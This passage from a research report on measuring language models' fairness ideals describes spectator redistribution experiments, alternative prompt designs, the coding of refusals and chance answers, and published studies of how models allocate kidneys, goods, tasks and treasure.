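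Roughly a third of all spectators gave procedural reasons when the screen included the box, compared with roughly a tenth when it didn't. Perhaps the box let people express a view that the baseline had discouraged, or perhaps people ticked it for other reasons and then justified what they had done. The workers' consent also limits how far the result applies to the standard Luck treatment, where nobody chooses the lottery and a spectator therefore can't appeal to a gamble that both workers accepted.

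Belguise and colleagues argue against a purely libertarian reading of their Chinese sample. Students were randomly assigned a starting division, and always keeping it was 11 percentage points less common when it was 12 to 0 than when it was 7 to 5. Libertarians would keep either division, so the excess at 7 to 5 must come from people who go along with a default unless it seems too unfair. Some of those who always kept 12 to 0 may still be libertarians, but counting everyone who left the division unchanged as libertarian overstates how many there are.

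"Non-intervention" can mean two things. One is that the lottery winner owns the 6 dollars and should have them. The other is that the spectator, as a stranger, has no standing to decide who gets them. Both views lead to the same choice when the default gives the winner the money. If a clerical mistake were about to send the 6 dollars to the loser, someone with the first view would correct it, while someone with the second might not.

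### What a language model might do instead of judging

A language model that leaves (6,0) alone is more likely to be deferring to the prompt than saving effort, because replying with option 1 takes no more work than replying with option 4. Training that rewards agreement and caution could teach a model to accept whatever arrangement a prompt describes, even in tasks that have nothing to do with fairness. The study by Belguise and colleagues offers a loose human parallel. Chinese students who always kept the default were more likely to claim that they had done what the researchers wanted.

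A model can also avoid judging in ways that the original screen didn't allow. It may decline to answer or propose a coin flip, much as models often favour random allocation of scarce medical resources. It may also pick the option that looks least controversial, which in this task is usually (3,3). A model that avoids taking sides in this way would be classified as egalitarian.

### Crossing the default with the cause of the gap

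To separate these explanations, a researcher can vary the default independently of what the workers earned. The Luck and Merit prompts stay the same up to the point where worker A has earned 6 dollars, and the researcher then adds one of four endings:

1. A clerk filled in the payment form before the result was known. It pays A 6 dollars and B nothing unless you choose otherwise.
2. The same, but the form pays A nothing and B 6 dollars.
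3. The same, but the form pays each worker 3 dollars.
4. The payment form is blank, and you have to choose a division.

The clerk's entry is a placeholder, so it gives neither worker a claim to the money. Every version lists the same seven divisions in the same order, with no separate heading for leaving things unchanged. Combining two causes with four endings gives eight cells, and 200 draws per cell gives 1,600 draws in total.

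The table gives the prediction for every cell, assuming that the meritocrat considers (5,1) fair after a contest:

| Rule or explanation | Cause | (6,0) default | (0,6) default | (3,3) default | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | Either | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Meritocratic | Lottery | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Meritocratic | Productivity | (5,1) | (5,1) | (5,1) | (5,1) |
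| Libertarian | Either | (6,0) | (6,0) | (6,0) | (6,0) |
| Meritocratic, *w* = 1/3 | Lottery | (4,2) | (2,4) | (3,3) | (3,3) |
| Meritocratic, *w* = 1/3 | Productivity | (5,1) | (3,3) | (4,2) | (5,1) |
| Deference to the default | Either | (6,0) | (0,6) | (3,3) | Depends on the underlying ideal |
| Reluctance to interfere | Either | (6,0) | (0,6) | (3,3) | (6,0) |
| Avoiding the choice | Either | (6,0) or refusal | (0,6) or refusal | (3,3) or refusal | Refusal or chance |
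| Picking what looks neutral | Either | (3,3) or chance | (3,3) or chance | (3,3) or chance | (3,3) or chance |

With a (6,0) default, a libertarian model gives the same answer as a model that defers, is reluctant to interfere or avoids choosing. A (0,6) default separates the libertarian model from the others, because only the libertarian model moves all the money back to worker A. Removing the default helps to separate the other three. A deferring model must then fall back on some ideal, while a model that is reluctant to interfere would presumably let the lottery or contest decide. A model that avoids choosing can no longer do so by accepting the default. Some overlap remains, since a deferring model may fall back on a libertarian ideal.

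No cell distinguishes an egalitarian model from one that picks (3,3) because it looks neutral. An extra batch of draws could add the option of letting another person decide. An egalitarian model has no reason to delegate, since the other person might not split the money equally, but a model that avoids taking sides may do so.

The researcher also needs a separate test for dislike of causing a loss. The default could be (3,0) and the only alternative (3,3), with the extra 3 dollars coming from the research budget. Nobody loses from the change, so a model that only avoids taking money from people should choose (3,3), while a model that defers to the default should keep (3,0).

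The averages also give an estimate of *w*. Suppose that, after a contest, a model gives worker B an average of 20 percent of the money with the (6,0) default and 60 percent with the (0,6) default. In the formula, B's share rises by *w* as *d* goes from 0 to 1, so *w* = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The fair share is then *m* = 0.2/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.33. These values predict 40 percent for B with the (3,3) default and 33 percent with no default, which can be checked against the remaining cells. If *w* is 1, *m* cannot be estimated from the answers.

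The individual draws still matter, because a model that keeps the default in 40 percent of draws and chooses (4,2) in the rest would produce the same averages as one that blends the two in those proportions every time.

Human data for the Merit half of this design may become available. In *A follow-up to default effects in fairness preference elicitation*, Valasek, Vorjohann and Wang (2025) planned to test a (6,0) default, a (3,3) default and no default after a performance contest, again with 250 people per version and country. They expected more intermediate choices than after a lottery, which would make the weight on the default easier to estimate. In their version without a default, people still decide after the work is done, which avoids the timing problem of the lottery experiment. However, both workers earn 3 dollars in their equal default, whereas the clerk's form leaves the original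 earnings at 6 and 0, so a researcher comparing a model with these people should use their wording in a separate run.

Even a researcher who cares only about merit needs the lottery cells. *Fair Predistribution* (Srinivasan, Wang and Valasek, 2025) describes a planned study in which productivity always determines the initial earnings, and notes that the researchers can't distinguish all the fairness types without knowing who would keep the default after a lottery.

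### Refusals and appeals to chance

Refusals and requests for a coin flip should each have their own category. A coin flip for the 6 dollars gives each worker 3 dollars on average, but one of them ends up with everything. The implemented inequality is therefore 0 if the researcher codes the average and 1 if the researcher codes the outcome. However, an answer such as "let the lottery result stand" selects (6,0), so it should be coded as that division.

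The choice of coding can change a model's apparent type. Suppose that a model gives these answers with the standard prompts:

| Answer | Luck | Merit |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to worker A | 20 | 70 |
| More to worker A, but not everything | 10 | 50 |
| Equal split | 110 | 40 |
| Refusal | 40 | 30 |
| Let chance decide | 20 | 10 |

The usual estimators then give:

| Coding | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | Other |
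|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both in the total as separate answers | 20% | 45% | 10% | 25% |
| Drop both | 25% | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Count refusals as (6,0) | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| Count chance as (3,3) | 25% | 45% | 10% | 20% |

Counting refusals as (6,0) triples the libertarian share. Under the (3,3) default, counting them as the default would turn them into equal splits instead.

Keeping every answer in the total is the safest main analysis, but it can overstate how meritocratic a model is. Refusals in Merit are counted as "other", while refusals in Luck raise the meritocratic estimate, because they lower the share of draws that favour the lottery winner and the estimator subtracts that share. A model that refused every Luck case and always favoured the better performer in Merit would be rated 100 percent meritocratic, even though it had never split lottery money equally.

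The researcher should therefore report the rates of refusal and of chance answers for each cell, next to the type shares and their possible ranges. If each refusal and chance answer above could have been any division, the libertarian share could be from 10 to 40 percent, the egalitarian share from 20 to 40 and the meritocratic share from 15 to 65. A model with such wide ranges has no clear fairness type, even if the estimates look precise after the researcher drops the refusals and chance answers.

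## What allocation experiments have shown about language models

At least one researcher has given a language model the Luck and Merit cases, but does not appear to have published how the model divided the money. In the published studies, models allocate kidneys, goods or work, or judge their own share of a pirate treasure. These studies show how models weigh responsibility, equality and total output, but none compares earnings from luck with earnings from performance.

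### A luck-and-merit experiment without published splits

Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna designed two experiments on how people supervise a model's decisions. In the first, *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), people and ChatGPT-4.1 acted as spectators and received the same instructions. They divided money between pairs of workers, where the gap between the two came from a lottery in some pairs and from performance in others. According to the registry's change log (2025), Paoli replaced the planned ChatGPT-5 with ChatGPT-4.1 shortly before the start in October 2025.

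A week later, the human spectators returned to review divisions. They saw whether a person or the model had made each one, but not what had caused the gap. For a small fee, they could learn the cause and change the division. Paoli found that they were no more likely to overrule the model's divisions than a person's. This is weak evidence about the model's fairness ideal, because a spectator who saw (6,0) couldn't tell, before paying, whether the model had rewarded performance or luck.

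The second experiment, described in the AEA RCT Registry's *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (2026), comes closer to measuring a model's fairness ideal directly. 300 people and 300 AI agents each decide one Luck pair and one Merit pair, in random order, and real workers receive the money. The only options are (4,0) and (2,2). Paoli plans to report the divisions by type of spectator (human or AI) and cause of the gap (luck or merit), which would provide the missing evidence. The registered end date is March 2027.

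Two options are enough to separate the three ideals when the same spectator decides both pairs. But a weak meritocrat who would give the lottery winner 3 of the 4 dollars must choose one of the extremes and will look either meritocratic or libertarian.

The registration doesn't name the model or explain how the 300 agents differ, so they may all be draws from one system. An agent that sees its first answer may also adjust its second. Since the order is random, analyzing only the first decisions would avoid this problem and still provide about 150 draws per treatment.

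### Responsible patients and random allocation

The kidney study by Hosseini and colleagues, from August 2026, is the closest published test of whether responsibility affects how models allocate. It tested 12 models in 19 configurations: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B.

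Patient A had healthy habits, while Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, models rated Patient B's responsibility for this behaviour at 4.43 on average, and people rated it at 4.42. Models rated Patient B slightly less responsible than people did for the disease (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing out on the transplant (3.37 against 3.56).

The allocation question left out the bad diet and removed any medical reason to prefer Patient A, because Patient B had stopped the harmful behaviour and had the same prospects after a transplant. Among people, 67.6 percent gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2 percent gave it to Patient B, and about 29.2 percent chose to decide randomly. Models decided randomly in 82.6 percent of their answers. They chose Patient A in 9.4 percent of answers with reasoning and 24.7 percent without. Models rated the unfairness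 of deciding based on Patient B's behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never decided randomly. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20 percent of trials.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judging a patient responsible and acting on that judgment. They have fairly good evidence that reasoning affects the judgment. In the seven models that ran with reasoning on and off, turning it on raised the responsibility rating by 0.36 points for the disease and by 0.56 for missing out on the transplant. Evidence for an effect on allocation is weaker. Random choices rose from 81.5 to 88.0 percent, mostly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choices of Patient A fell from 32.8 to 1.7 percent of its answers and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9 to 46.1 percent.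 The other five models chose Patient A at most 5 percent of the time in either mode, so reasoning had little room to lower that rate.

### Egalitarianism, medicine or avoidance

Hosseini and colleagues interpret the random choices as a commitment to equal treatment, regardless of what a patient deserves. A kidney can't be split, so equal chances are the closest equivalent to (3,3). The models' explanations fit this interpretation. In a separate run with five reasoning configurations, the models rated Patient B as highly responsible but still decided randomly in 279 answers. In 97 percent of these, the model acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. But the researchers sorted the explanations with a coarse keyword search, and a model that picks randomly for some other reason could easily describe its choice as fair afterwards.

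Alternatively, the models may be avoiding a judgment about who deserves to live. To find out whether the wording of the third option mattered, the researchers gave it four different labels and tested five models:

| Label of the third option | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The researchers treat the lower figure for declining as evidence of a preference for equal chances. That fits some of the answers, since models pick the third option about 20 percentage points less often when it means declining instead of holding a lottery. But a preference for equal chances gives a model little reason to decline, because declining gives neither patient a chance of anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite picked the third option every time under all four labels. For those two models,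 the test can't distinguish a preference for equal chances from a preference for not choosing.

Models do make some choices between patients, though. Hosseini and colleagues cite Dickerson and colleagues (2025), who found that models rarely flipped a coin when patients differed in age, health or number of dependents. In Hosseini and colleagues' own results, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off always decided randomly about kidneys and lung cancer treatment, but chose Patient A in 85 percent of trials about hip replacements. Smoking doesn't cause the hip disease in that scenario, but it makes complications after surgery more likely. The model was apparently willing to choose for a medical reason but not for blame alone. Few models differed this much between scenarios, and the difference across all models isn't statistically significant.

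That leaves the possibility that models have learned a medical norm that doctors shouldn't ration care according to blame. The similar results for kidneys, lungs and hips can't rule this out because all three are medical. A better test would keep the same structure but move the choice outside medicine. For example, two workers could be candidates for one indivisible 6-dollar bonus, where one did worse because of carelessness. If models still decided randomly, the norm would have to extend beyond medicine. Until someone runs such a test, the medical explanation seems at least as plausible as general egalitarianism.

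Another result suggests that models are not purely egalitarian. Models chose Patient A in 24.2 percent of answers when Patient B knew about the health risks, and in 7.5 percent when Patient B neither knew nor had easy access to the information. An egalitarian who ignores causes would choose Patient A equally often in both cases. Subtracting the two figures, much as the Luck and Merit estimator does, gives about 17 percentage points of answers that depend on responsibility. People held Patient B's behaviour against the patient more often than models did, but their choices changed much less with what Patient B could have known.

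### Goods that people value differently

Models looked more egalitarian than people in the kidney study, but an earlier study by Hosseini and Khanna found roughly the opposite. It was first released in February 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had put to people in 2007, and sampled 100 responses per problem. Each problem lists several goods, sometimes with a little money, and how much each good is worth to each person. The task is to find the fairest division.

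One problem has three people, three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets good 1, B gets good 2 plus the money and C gets good 3, each has a share worth 45, for a total of 135. If each good goes to whoever values it most, C gets goods 1 and 3, B gets good 2, and the total including the money is 140, but A gets at most 5. The equal division was proposed by 55.1 percent of the people. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of draws, Gemini in 2 percent, and Claude and Llama never did.

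These are the shares of answers with each property across all ten problems. An answer can have more than one.

| Property | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible gap in value | 30.7% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.9% | 6.5% |
| Largest possible total value | 12.4% | 24.3% | 17.0% | 16.8% | 36.2% |
| Nobody prefers another's bundle | 43.8% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 38.6% | 25.8% |

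Hosseini and Khanna conclude that models put efficiency ahead of equality. The first two rows of the table support this, but some of the models' answers that count as unequal may be nearly equal. In the example, giving each person the right good and then splitting the money evenly would leave the three with about 46.7, 41.7 and 46.7, which the table doesn't count as equal.

### Inability or a different ideal

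A model can only propose an equal division if it finds one. With four goods and three people, there are 256 ways to hand out the goods, including those that leave some unassigned, and often only one gives everyone the same value. Models' explanations showed that they often took a shortcut, giving out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. This tends to produce a high total value or little envy, but rarely equality. The explanations also contained plain errors, such as comparing two numbers incorrectly.

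Hosseini and Khanna offered models a list of four or five divisions to see what they would choose without having to search for one. In one problem, without a list, 32.6 percent of people proposed the only perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 draws and the other models never did. When the list included that division, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each picked it more than 80 percent of the time, although another option was free of envy and wasted nothing.

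Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B hardly changed. Gemini picked perfectly equal divisions from the lists in less than 2 percent of answers, and Llama in less than 1 percent. In another test, every option was unequal, and the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72. Gemini picked the largest gap in 93 percent of draws and Llama in 73 percent. GPT-4o picked the smallest in 89 percent and Claude in 73 percent.

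When the prompt told models to aim for equality, GPT-4o found the perfectly equal division in 3 to 37 percent of draws, depending on the problem, and Claude found it in at most 12 percent. Claude succeeded in at least 85 percent of draws when told to maximise total value. If a model fails to divide money equally when instructed to, its failure to do so without instruction is weak evidence about which ideal it applies.

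GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then, more likely proposed unequal divisions because they couldn't find equal ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B probably gave more weight to total value, since they chose unequal divisions even when an equal one was among the options. They may also have misread the values, but random misreading wouldn't make Gemini pick the division with the largest gap 93 times out of 100.

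Newer models are far better at this kind of search than these older ones, so inability should matter less today. It shouldn't matter at all in the 6-dollar task, where (3,3) is easy to find. That task also lists seven divisions, which makes it more like the test with a list than the one without.

### Assigning work to unequal recipients

Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 20 models in a longer task in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (October 2025). Each model acts as a manager that assigns questions, one at a time, to 12 recipients over roughly 100 rounds. The recipients are smaller language models of very different ability. After each round, the manager sees how efficient and how unequal its assignments have been so far.

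Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which depends on their length. Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each recipient has received. If *k* of the 12 recipients share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, fairness is *k*/12, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to six recipients with equal work and six with none. The overall score multiplies fairness by efficiency in each simulation. The table compares four of the models with three simple rules:

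| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Kimi-K2-0711 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

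Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian and accept severe inequality for the sake of output. Every model did distribute work less evenly than random choice would, but the models were poor at maximising output. The most efficient model, Hunyuan-TurboS, was little more than half as efficient as the rule that favours the best performers. GPT-5-High was only slightly more efficient than the rule that spreads tasks evenly, and it produced far more inequality. Random choice scored better overall than 15 of the 20 models.

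Part of the explanation is that many models relied on the wrong information. Each recipient had a public rating of general ability, and the models that rank highest as chatbots tended to follow these ratings instead of the recipients' actual results. The prompt included only the three most recent rounds of history, which may have encouraged this. Following the ratings could reflect a failed attempt to maximise output or a judgement that highly rated recipients have earned more. The task can't separate these because the recipients who would produce the most are also the ones a meritocrat might favour.

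It's also unclear whether the tasks are a benefit. The researchers treat them as job opportunities, but the recipients are programs, and the model may have treated the tasks as work to be done. A manager who assigns the hardest jobs to the best employee can still believe in equal pay, so the way a model assigns tasks may not show how it would divide money.

Shi and colleagues then added one of four messages to the instructions of ten models, the top five and bottom five on the leaderboard. The table shows the average changes:

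| Message | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a reward for equal distribution | +0.08 | −7.28 |
| Threatens a penalty for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 |
| Cites evidence and social norms in favour of fairness | +0.03 | −2.69 |
| Presents fairness as a value in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 |

The threat had its largest effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.72. The researchers compare these results to human susceptibility to social influence. A simpler interpretation is that the model infers what the user wants from a threat or reward and partly complies. The two moral arguments are a better test of whether a model can be persuaded, and they had little effect.

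Limiting each explanation to one sentence had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45, and its efficiency rose. As with the kidney allocations, more reasoning was associated with more equal treatment, although GPT-5-High, which reasons at length, had the lowest fairness of all 20 models.

### Judging one's own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) asked models to judge a division instead of making one. Each model played one of four pirates who had split ten items of treasure. The researchers told it what the items were worth to it and which ones it had received, then asked whether it would accept its share or, in some versions, swap with another pirate. For each model, they created 150 participants, matched them with 150 people from an earlier study and gave both groups the same ten questions.

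In one case, the pirate's share is worth 73 dollars out of 236. This is more than a quarter of the total (59 dollars), so it meets a standard called proportionality. The pirate may still prefer someone else's bundle, in which case the division fails a stricter standard called envy-freeness.

People and models ranked the standards in the same order, but most models were much less likely to accept shares that met proportionality or one of two weaker standards. When they could see every bundle, people accepted 86 percent of these shares. GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 19 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted 14 percent. DeepSeek-70B, a smaller reasoning model, was closer to people at 73 percent. Most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did.

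Some versions also showed how much the other pirates valued their own bundles. Every model made more than 80 percent of the available swaps that harmed neither side, while people made fewer than half. Most models never made a swap that left them worse off and helped another pirate, but a substantial share of people did.

The study's most useful result for the spectator task is that the models' main criterion changed with the decision they had to make, even when the treasure was divided in the same way. Han and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to label the main criterion in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4-14B, and a second labelling model agreed substantially with it. When the three models saw only their own bundle and had to say whether it was acceptable, they usually checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When they had to decide on a swap, they mostly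 considered only their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

The study is weak evidence about a spectator's fairness ideal because the pirate has a stake in the answer. A refusal to accept 73 dollars could reflect a strict view of fairness or a desire for more treasure. Economists turned to spectators to avoid this ambiguity. Han and colleagues also left out merit and need, and none of the pirates had earned anything.

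### Equal in one task, unequal in another

| Study | Models | Source of inequality | Who benefits | Answer format | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Khanna, February 2025 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 70B | People value the goods differently | Two or more people, usually not the model | Propose a division, or pick one from a list | Proposals favour total value; GPT-4o and Claude pick equality from a list |
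| Shi and colleagues, October 2025 | 20 models, including GPT-5-High, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Recipients differ in ability | 12 smaller language models | Choose a recipient, about 100 times | Work goes disproportionately to some recipients, often with little gain in output |
| Hosseini and colleagues, August 2026 | 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | One patient's past behaviour | One of two patients | Patient A, Patient B or random | Models assign responsibility as people do but mostly choose randomly |
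| Han and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4-14B | An unexplained division of treasure | The model's own character and three others | Accept or reject, or keep or swap | Most models are stricter than people and prefer envy-free shares |

The contrast between egalitarian and output-maximising results is partly a comparison of different models. None of the 12 models in the kidney study were included in the main tests of the other three studies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and nobody has shown that these behave like the versions in the table.

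The tasks also differ in whether equality reduces the total benefit. The two kidney patients have the same prospects, so choosing between them at random doesn't reduce the expected benefit. With the goods and the work assignments, equality usually lowers the total. A model could therefore produce all three results by choosing the largest total and treating people equally when options tie. It would then choose randomly between the patients, give each good to whoever values it most and assign work to the best performers.

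Under the same rule, a model doing the 6-dollar task would choose (3,3) in both Luck and Merit, where every division adds up to 6 dollars, and the usual estimators would classify it as 100 percent egalitarian. In the Efficiency treatment, where equality costs 2 dollars, the model would choose (6,0). Implemented inequality would rise from 0 to 1, whereas it barely changed among the Americans and Norwegians in the original experiment. An experiment without the Efficiency treatment would not detect this difference.

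The rule doesn't fit every model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up total value for equality when they chose from a list. In the hip scenario, models chose Patient A in only 23 percent of answers, although Patient A was less likely to have complications. These exceptions fit better with the idea that a model's criterion depends on the kind of decision. A model may draw on medical ethics when a prompt is about transplants, and on management practice when it is about assigning tasks. The 6-dollar prompt mentions an online job and its pay, which could suggest equal pay for equal work or payment by results. None of the four studies shows which a model would apply.

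## How wording and answer format change a model's split

A model applies a fairness ideal only if its split depends on the facts that matter to that ideal. In the 6-dollar task, these facts include whether a lottery or productivity caused the gap between the workers and which worker tried harder. The rest is presentation, such as which worker comes first in the prompt, what the workers are called and whether the amount is written as "$6" or "6 USD". If a change in presentation changes the split, the new split isn't evidence that the model applies an ideal, even if it looks meritocratic.

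It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change to the prompt should affect the split. A name can suggest a worker's gender or origin, and a much larger sum might make it worse for one worker to get nothing. Before sampling any responses, the researcher should therefore decide which changes ought to be irrelevant.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, also distinguished changes to content from changes to presentation when testing 12 small models on economic games. Changes to content, such as giving the model a selfish character, reliably shifted behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes to presentation alone did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those shifts were very large.

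### Order and labels

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Swapping the order in which the prompt listed these two actions lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

Labels can matter as much as order. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q in a game about an AI development race. Behaviour differed from a control version in six comparisons when P meant safe, but in none of them when Q did, although the game was identical. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues found in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more in a dictator game when the prompt called the currency "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin". Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an equal split throughout.

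In the standard spectator menu, (6,0) comes first and (3,3) fourth of seven. A model that favours the first option would look libertarian, and one that favours the middle would look egalitarian. Reversing the list exposes a preference for first place but not for the middle, because (3,3) stays fourth. Rotating the list exposes both. Each of seven versions starts with a different division and continues in the same cycle, so every division appears once in every place.

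Balancing the order of the answers doesn't remove every bias. In a yes/no question, a model's preference for a word is normally hard to separate from its preference for a position or a verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. The trials asked about both approval and opposition, presented the answers in both orders and replaced yes and no with neutral labels. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had an apparent bias of −0.91, with −0.70 due to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever answer came last. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no apparent bias (−0.08), but with neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. A researcher who asks whether worker A should keep the money should therefore also ask whether worker B should get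 some of it.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites evidence that the order and wording of scenarios shift people's moral judgments too, and describes it as unsettled whether models' judgments shift more. The human spectators' choices are therefore not a standard independent of wording.

### Menus, amounts and open questions

Offering a menu of divisions can change which one a model picks, as it did in Hosseini and Khanna's goods problems, and can also hide indecision. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models which of two values they preferred and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of those two answers in between 48.2 and 100 percent of cases. A menu of seven divisions would have forced these models to pick one, so a small extra batch with "it depends" as an option is worth running.

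Small phrases in the instructions also affect a model's choices. For example, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that permission wording weakened the effect of a stated default in both games it tested.

A larger difference appeared in *TPvG*, by Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), where 11 models could spend money to weaken electric shocks to another person. Models kept £0.36 on average when the prompt described the situation and asked once what they would do. A richer description raised this by only £0.18, but models kept £7.28 when they decided one trial at a time. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the question also changed from "What would you choose to do?" to a request for an amount. The models also had a stake in the money, so the size of the shift may not carry over to spectators. Still, the result suggests treating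 an open question and a request for an amount of money as different formats.

Free text is a practical third format. Huang had models state their decisions in their own words and used a separate model to classify them. Classifiers from two model families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers that both scored, and the classifications correlated closely with the models' numerical ratings (median 0.87).

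### Asking for a "fair" split

The spectator prompt has the model choose what each worker receives, without mentioning fairness. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, show that the goal stated in a prompt can change how a model allocates goods. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide indivisible goods "fairly", given how much each person valued each good. Most of the problems were random, typically with 15 goods and five people, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

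The main fairness score reflects how much people would envy each other if one item were removed from the other person's bundle. If your goods are worth 30 to you and mine are worth 70 to you, removing an item you value at 20 from my bundle leaves it worth 50 to you, so your score is 30/50 = 0.6. The allocation's score is the lowest across all pairs, with a maximum of 1. Efficiency is the total value as a share of the highest possible total.

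| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values | 100% | 86% |

The researchers then changed the story so that the goods were objects for people, heirlooms for siblings whose parent had died, or machines for teams in a company. For all three models, the fairness and efficiency scores stayed close to those for the plain version. But the story arguably affects which split is appropriate, since siblings may have equal claims to an inheritance, while a company may want each machine where it produces the most. The stable scores could therefore mean either that irrelevant details don't affect the models' splits or that relevant details don't affect them enough. Cookson and colleagues suspect that a longer description would have had more effect.

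Rearranging the numbers had a small effect. Listing everyone's value for one good at a time, instead of one person's values for all goods, made Claude's and Gemini's splits more efficient. According to the paper's introduction, their splits also became slightly fairer, but the results section reports lower fairness scores. GPT-4o's splits hardly changed.

The wording of the goal mattered more. When the prompt defined the envy criterion and presented it as fairness, all three models scored higher than when it used only the word "fairly", but their scores still fell as the conflict between fairness and efficiency grew. When the prompt presented the same criterion as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or goods, the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini no longer fell, while Claude still favoured efficiency. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the word "fair" triggers a model's own notion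 of fairness, which competes with the stated criterion.

The effect of adding "fair" to the spectator task is unknown because the experiments didn't include a prompt with no goal. Researchers should run both versions and report the results separately, since "choose a fair division" measures what the model treats as fair, and "choose a division" measures how it divides the money when the prompt doesn't mention fairness.

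### Roles and moods

Some prompts assign the model a role that determines its answer. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses dictator-game prompts that differ in only one word, with either "generous" or "selfish" before "decision maker". If the model's split matches that word, it shows that the model can follow an assigned role.

System prompts, the background instructions that a company or user gives a model before the conversation, can also affect how it divides money. Einwiller and colleagues tested eight system prompts on eight models. Short ones such as "You are a helpful assistant" usually changed little, but a long one from DeepSeek's own product made four of the models markedly more generous. A model in a company's app may therefore divide money differently from the same model without the app's instructions.

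Inducing an emotion in a model has mixed effects on how much it gives. In *Sparks of Rationality*, by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), inducing sadness made a small Qwen3 model give more in a dictator game, but emotional prompts had no consistent effect on how much help it assigned to welfare recipients. Such prompts often produced exaggerated behaviour. For instance, a model primed with mild fear never chose a gamble.

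People also respond to context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding emotional detail, relationships or consequences to a dilemma made people more willing to break a moral rule. Some of that detail may be morally relevant, such as a promise to a friend, but a spectator's own sadness doesn't affect what either worker deserves.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

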